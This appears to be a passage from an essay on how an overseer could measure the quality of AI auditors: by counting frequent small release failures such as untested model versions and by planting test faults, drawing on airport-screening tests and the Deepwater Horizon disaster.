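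A catastrophe involving an AI model is meant never to happen, so a clean record is weak evidence of how good an AI auditor is, just as it is for an IVO. Pooling the whole industry's record would not help much. If ten large developers went a decade without a catastrophe, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk at each was below about 3%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay equally dangerous throughout.

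Smaller failures are frequent enough to count. If each of the ten developers released 40 models a year, auditors would have 400 releases to examine. Suppose that for 5% of these releases, staff tested only an earlier version of the model, as at the example developer, and that the rate fell to 1% after audits began. The yearly count would drop from 20 to four, which is too large a fall to put down to chance. The count would measure the developers' conduct, but an overseer would need to know which failures the auditors missed to measure the auditors' performance.

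Airport security has the same problem because real attackers are very rare, so the US government sends undercover testers through checkpoints with fake weapons and explosives. In 2015, news reports revealed that screeners had missed 67 of 70. An AI overseer could arrange with developers to plant faults in their release files, such as a forged review or a mismatched version number. If one auditor found 18 of 20 planted faults and another found seven, the overseer would know which one to investigate without waiting for a disaster.

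The choice of which failures to count matters a lot. When an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers in April 2010, managers were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. That record measured ordinary workplace accidents, not control of the well. An AI overseer should therefore give little weight to late filings and concentrate on failures that could lead to the release of a dangerous model, such as untested versions and bypassed release blocks.
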